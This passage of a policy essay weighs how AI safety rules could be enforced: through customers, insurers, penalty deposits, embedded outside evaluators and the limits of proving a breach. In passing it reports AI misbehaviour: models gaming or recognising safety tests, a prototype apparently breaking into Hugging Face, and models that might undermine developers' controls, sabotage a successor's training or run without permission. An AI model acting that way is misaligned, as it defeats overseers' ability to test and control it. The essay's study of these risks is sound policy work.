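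Customers demand SOC 2 reports because a leak of their own data would hurt them. A bank has much less reason to reject a model that might help a stranger make a biological weapon, particularly if competing banks will use the same model. Internet companies had similarly weak reasons to filter forged packets, since the benefits went to other networks. Business customers could therefore be good at enforcing rules on reliability and privacy but poor at enforcing rules meant to prevent catastrophes.

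Governments can put conditions on what they buy. US agencies generally require cloud services to pass a federal security review called FedRAMP, which uses accredited outside assessors. A comparable rule for AI models would make certification more valuable, but only to companies that want government business. In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A company might accept losing such a contract to release an important model three months earlier.

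### Why insurers have little influence so far

Some insurers have been trying to avoid AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional clauses, effective January 2026, that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one source told the newspaper the figure was much lower. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

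An insurer can set conditions only for a company that wants its cover. Reactor owners have to insure their plants, but American law does not generally require AI developers to insure against the harm their models might do. A rich developer can pay ordinary claims itself, and no insurer could pay for the worst disasters. The SAFE AI Act's liability rules might make cover more attractive by exposing developers to more claims.

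Insurers can do more about smaller and more predictable losses. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, ties insurance for AI agents to audits against its own standard. This could encourage businesses to prevent agents from leaking data or wrongly promising refunds. But such audits give an insurer little basis for pricing the risk that a much more capable model will escape its developer's control.

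Developers could also insure one another, as nuclear utilities do through NEIL. Each would then have a financial reason to support strict inspections of the others. But three companies cannot spread a large loss far. If one caused $9 billion of damage and they shared it equally, each would owe $3 billion, possibly just as customers and investors were losing confidence in all of them.

### The sanction that would outweigh a three-month delay

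Suppose a developer's own tests find a dangerous ability in a model it is about to release. An industry body requires the developer to spend three months fixing the problem, but nobody outside the company has seen the test results. The developer considers only money and makes the following assumptions.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $24 billion |
| Profit from the new model that the delay destroys | $500 million a month |
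| Profit from customers that an on-time release would win or keep | $1.2 billion |
| Cost of staff and computers left idle | $300 million |
| Chance that the body discovers a hidden test result (p) | 0.5 |
| Value of benefits reserved for members in good standing (b) | $200 million |

The cost of complying, c, is $1.5 billion in profit from the model, $1.2 billion from customers and $300 million for idle resources, or $3 billion in total. A developer that hides the result successfully also keeps the benefits of membership, so the version of the compliance condition that applies is

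c ≤ p·(s + b)

With these numbers, 3 ≤ 0.5 × (s + 0.2), so the sanction s must be at least $5.8 billion, almost a quarter of the developer's annual revenue.

The next table applies the same condition to smaller penalties, assuming that each month of delay costs $1 billion and that an authority imposes the maximum fine whenever the body discovers the breach.

| Penalty in addition to losing member benefits | s | Longest delay the developer would accept |
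|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 3 days |
| Maximum under SB 53 for one violation | $1 million | 3 days |
| 3 percent of turnover under the EU AI Act | $720 million | 14 days |
| Penalty needed for the full delay | $5.8 billion | 3 months |

The size of the sanction needed depends heavily on how likely the body is to discover the hidden result. About $3.1 billion would be enough if the chance of discovery were 90 percent, but the sanction would have to be $11.8 billion if the chance were 25 percent.

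Making every member observe the same delay would not lower the sanction needed in this example, because the developer could then win the $1.2 billion from the others by cheating.

A power to withdraw the model would also be too weak by itself. The developer would have had to wait three months anyway, so if the worst penalty is an order to wait later, it would lose little by releasing early. The regulator would need to add a fine or run its own tests before release, when the developer had not yet gained anything.

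Real companies have other reasons to comply. The developer might face lawsuits, lose employees who objected to the release, or have directors unwilling to risk a disaster for any amount of money. It might also recover some sales after the delay. The figures show only how large a purely financial penalty would have to be if those considerations did not change the decision.

### Penalties agreed in advance

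Companies can also give an industry body power by contract, as some western utilities did with their regional council after 1996. AI developers could go further and each place a deposit with a trustee. An independent arbitrator would decide whether a member had broken the rules, and a member that resigned during an investigation would not get its deposit back until the case ended. Forfeited deposits could go to a safety research charity, so that competitors would not profit from a ruling against a member.

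Enforcing the delay in the example would require a deposit of $5.8 billion from each member. If a company could earn 10 percent a year by investing that money in its business, but the trustee earned 4 percent, the deposit would cost the company about $350 million a year. Google could afford that more easily than a developer that relies on investors to pay for its next model.

American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that greatly exceeds a reasonable estimate of the loss from a breach. The companies would therefore have to explain how one developer's early release could cost the others billions. The same explanation might hurt them in an antitrust case, since it would show how much each stood to gain from keeping a rival's model off the market.

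Smaller deposits could enforce less costly duties, such as reporting incidents on time and letting inspectors in. Starting with these duties would be more realistic, and better inspection would raise the chance of detecting violations of the rules that cost more to follow.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Some developers have begun to let outsiders examine their internal work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had received access similar to an employee's. The company argued that evaluators should see the evidence and publish their conclusions, because it could not publish everything relevant to safety without helping criminals or competitors.

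Six METR employees work with Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in certain sensitive categories, and it decides what falls into those categories.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers often have to trust its judgment because they can't see the evidence behind it.

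In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised outside researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms on which the non-profit research lab reviews OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Its staff have six weeks from early December to do the review. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI decides whether they get anything more. Transluce accepts no payment and can publicly report any request that OpenAI refuses.

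Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which might act on them. But the terms do not allow it to publish results about internal-only models, so other developers and the public will not see those. No group comparable to the chief executives who saw INPO's ratings would see them either.

A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developers' controls (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish information from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could also hold back a warning that only an employee could give. At Peach Bottom, the decisive evidence came from engineers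 who had watched the crews at night.

Mowshowitz considers the evaluators credible and welcomes the pilots, but concludes that the pilots fall short of Altman's promise. He also notes a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company that might buy its evaluator has an unusual kind of influence over it, even if the evaluator declines.

Anthropic has compared METR's staff to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, and that METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. The objection about authority is strong, since a bank cannot dismiss a government examiner whose report it dislikes. But evaluators without authority can still be useful to a body that has it. Anthropic set 15 December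 as its target for proposing how governments could support such evaluators and protect their independence.

### Whether anyone can prove a breach

Good access does not help much if nobody agrees on what counts as a violation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models had reached an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If evaluators with extensive private data can say only that a breach is plausible, an arbitrator would struggle to justify taking $5.8 billion from a company.

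Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks the field lacks the basic knowledge that safety standards require. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody has settled on methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may score well on a safety test because it learned in training to pass such tests. Companies also make safety claims too vague for outsiders to prove or disprove.

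Cotra wants evaluators to publish much more of their evidence, so that other scientists can judge their conclusions and competitors can learn which precautions work. This is difficult, as Anthropic's redactions show, because the details that would let another company copy a precaution may also reveal how to train a better model.

An industry body could start by enforcing duties that are easier to observe. An inspector can tell whether a company ran a required test, reported an incident within 15 days or let a model operate without monitoring. Such rules are useful, but a company could follow all of them and still release a dangerous model.

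### Developers and models beyond its reach

A body with three members would find it hard to punish even a clear breach. If Anthropic were expelled, Google and OpenAI would have to compete with a developer that no longer followed their rules, and they might soon want to relax those rules. Letting outsiders decide each case would keep the other members from blocking a penalty, but they could still leave afterwards.

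Developers outside the body create the same pressure. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in April, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the leading ones, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If that was right, a three-month delay would use up at least half of the leaders' advantage. A delay also cannot affect copies of open models that people have already downloaded.

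The EU can fine a foreign developer that offers a model in Europe, and the United States could restrict the use of foreign models at home. A private body could do neither. Its members might accept a short test that puts them at some competitive disadvantage, but they are unlikely to accept a long delay unless governments also restrain companies outside the body.

Customers have no leverage over a model that a company uses only internally. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing shortly before release could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development. An internal model could also sabotage the training of its successor or run without permission on the company's computers.

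Of the three federal bills, the SAFE AI Act deals with internal use most directly because government evaluators would test a model before its developer used it internally. Large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal models, but they make those assessments themselves. A cloud company can see how much computing power a developer uses without knowing what the model is doing.

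Any standard would also need frequent revision. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, so a test that works on one generation may give misleading results on the next. Legislation could state the general duty and leave the detailed tests to an expert body that could revise them within weeks. Its members would know which tests had stopped working, but they would also have a reason to weaken tests that delayed their own products. A public agency should therefore have to approve any change that makes a test easier to pass, while stricter tests could take effect at once.
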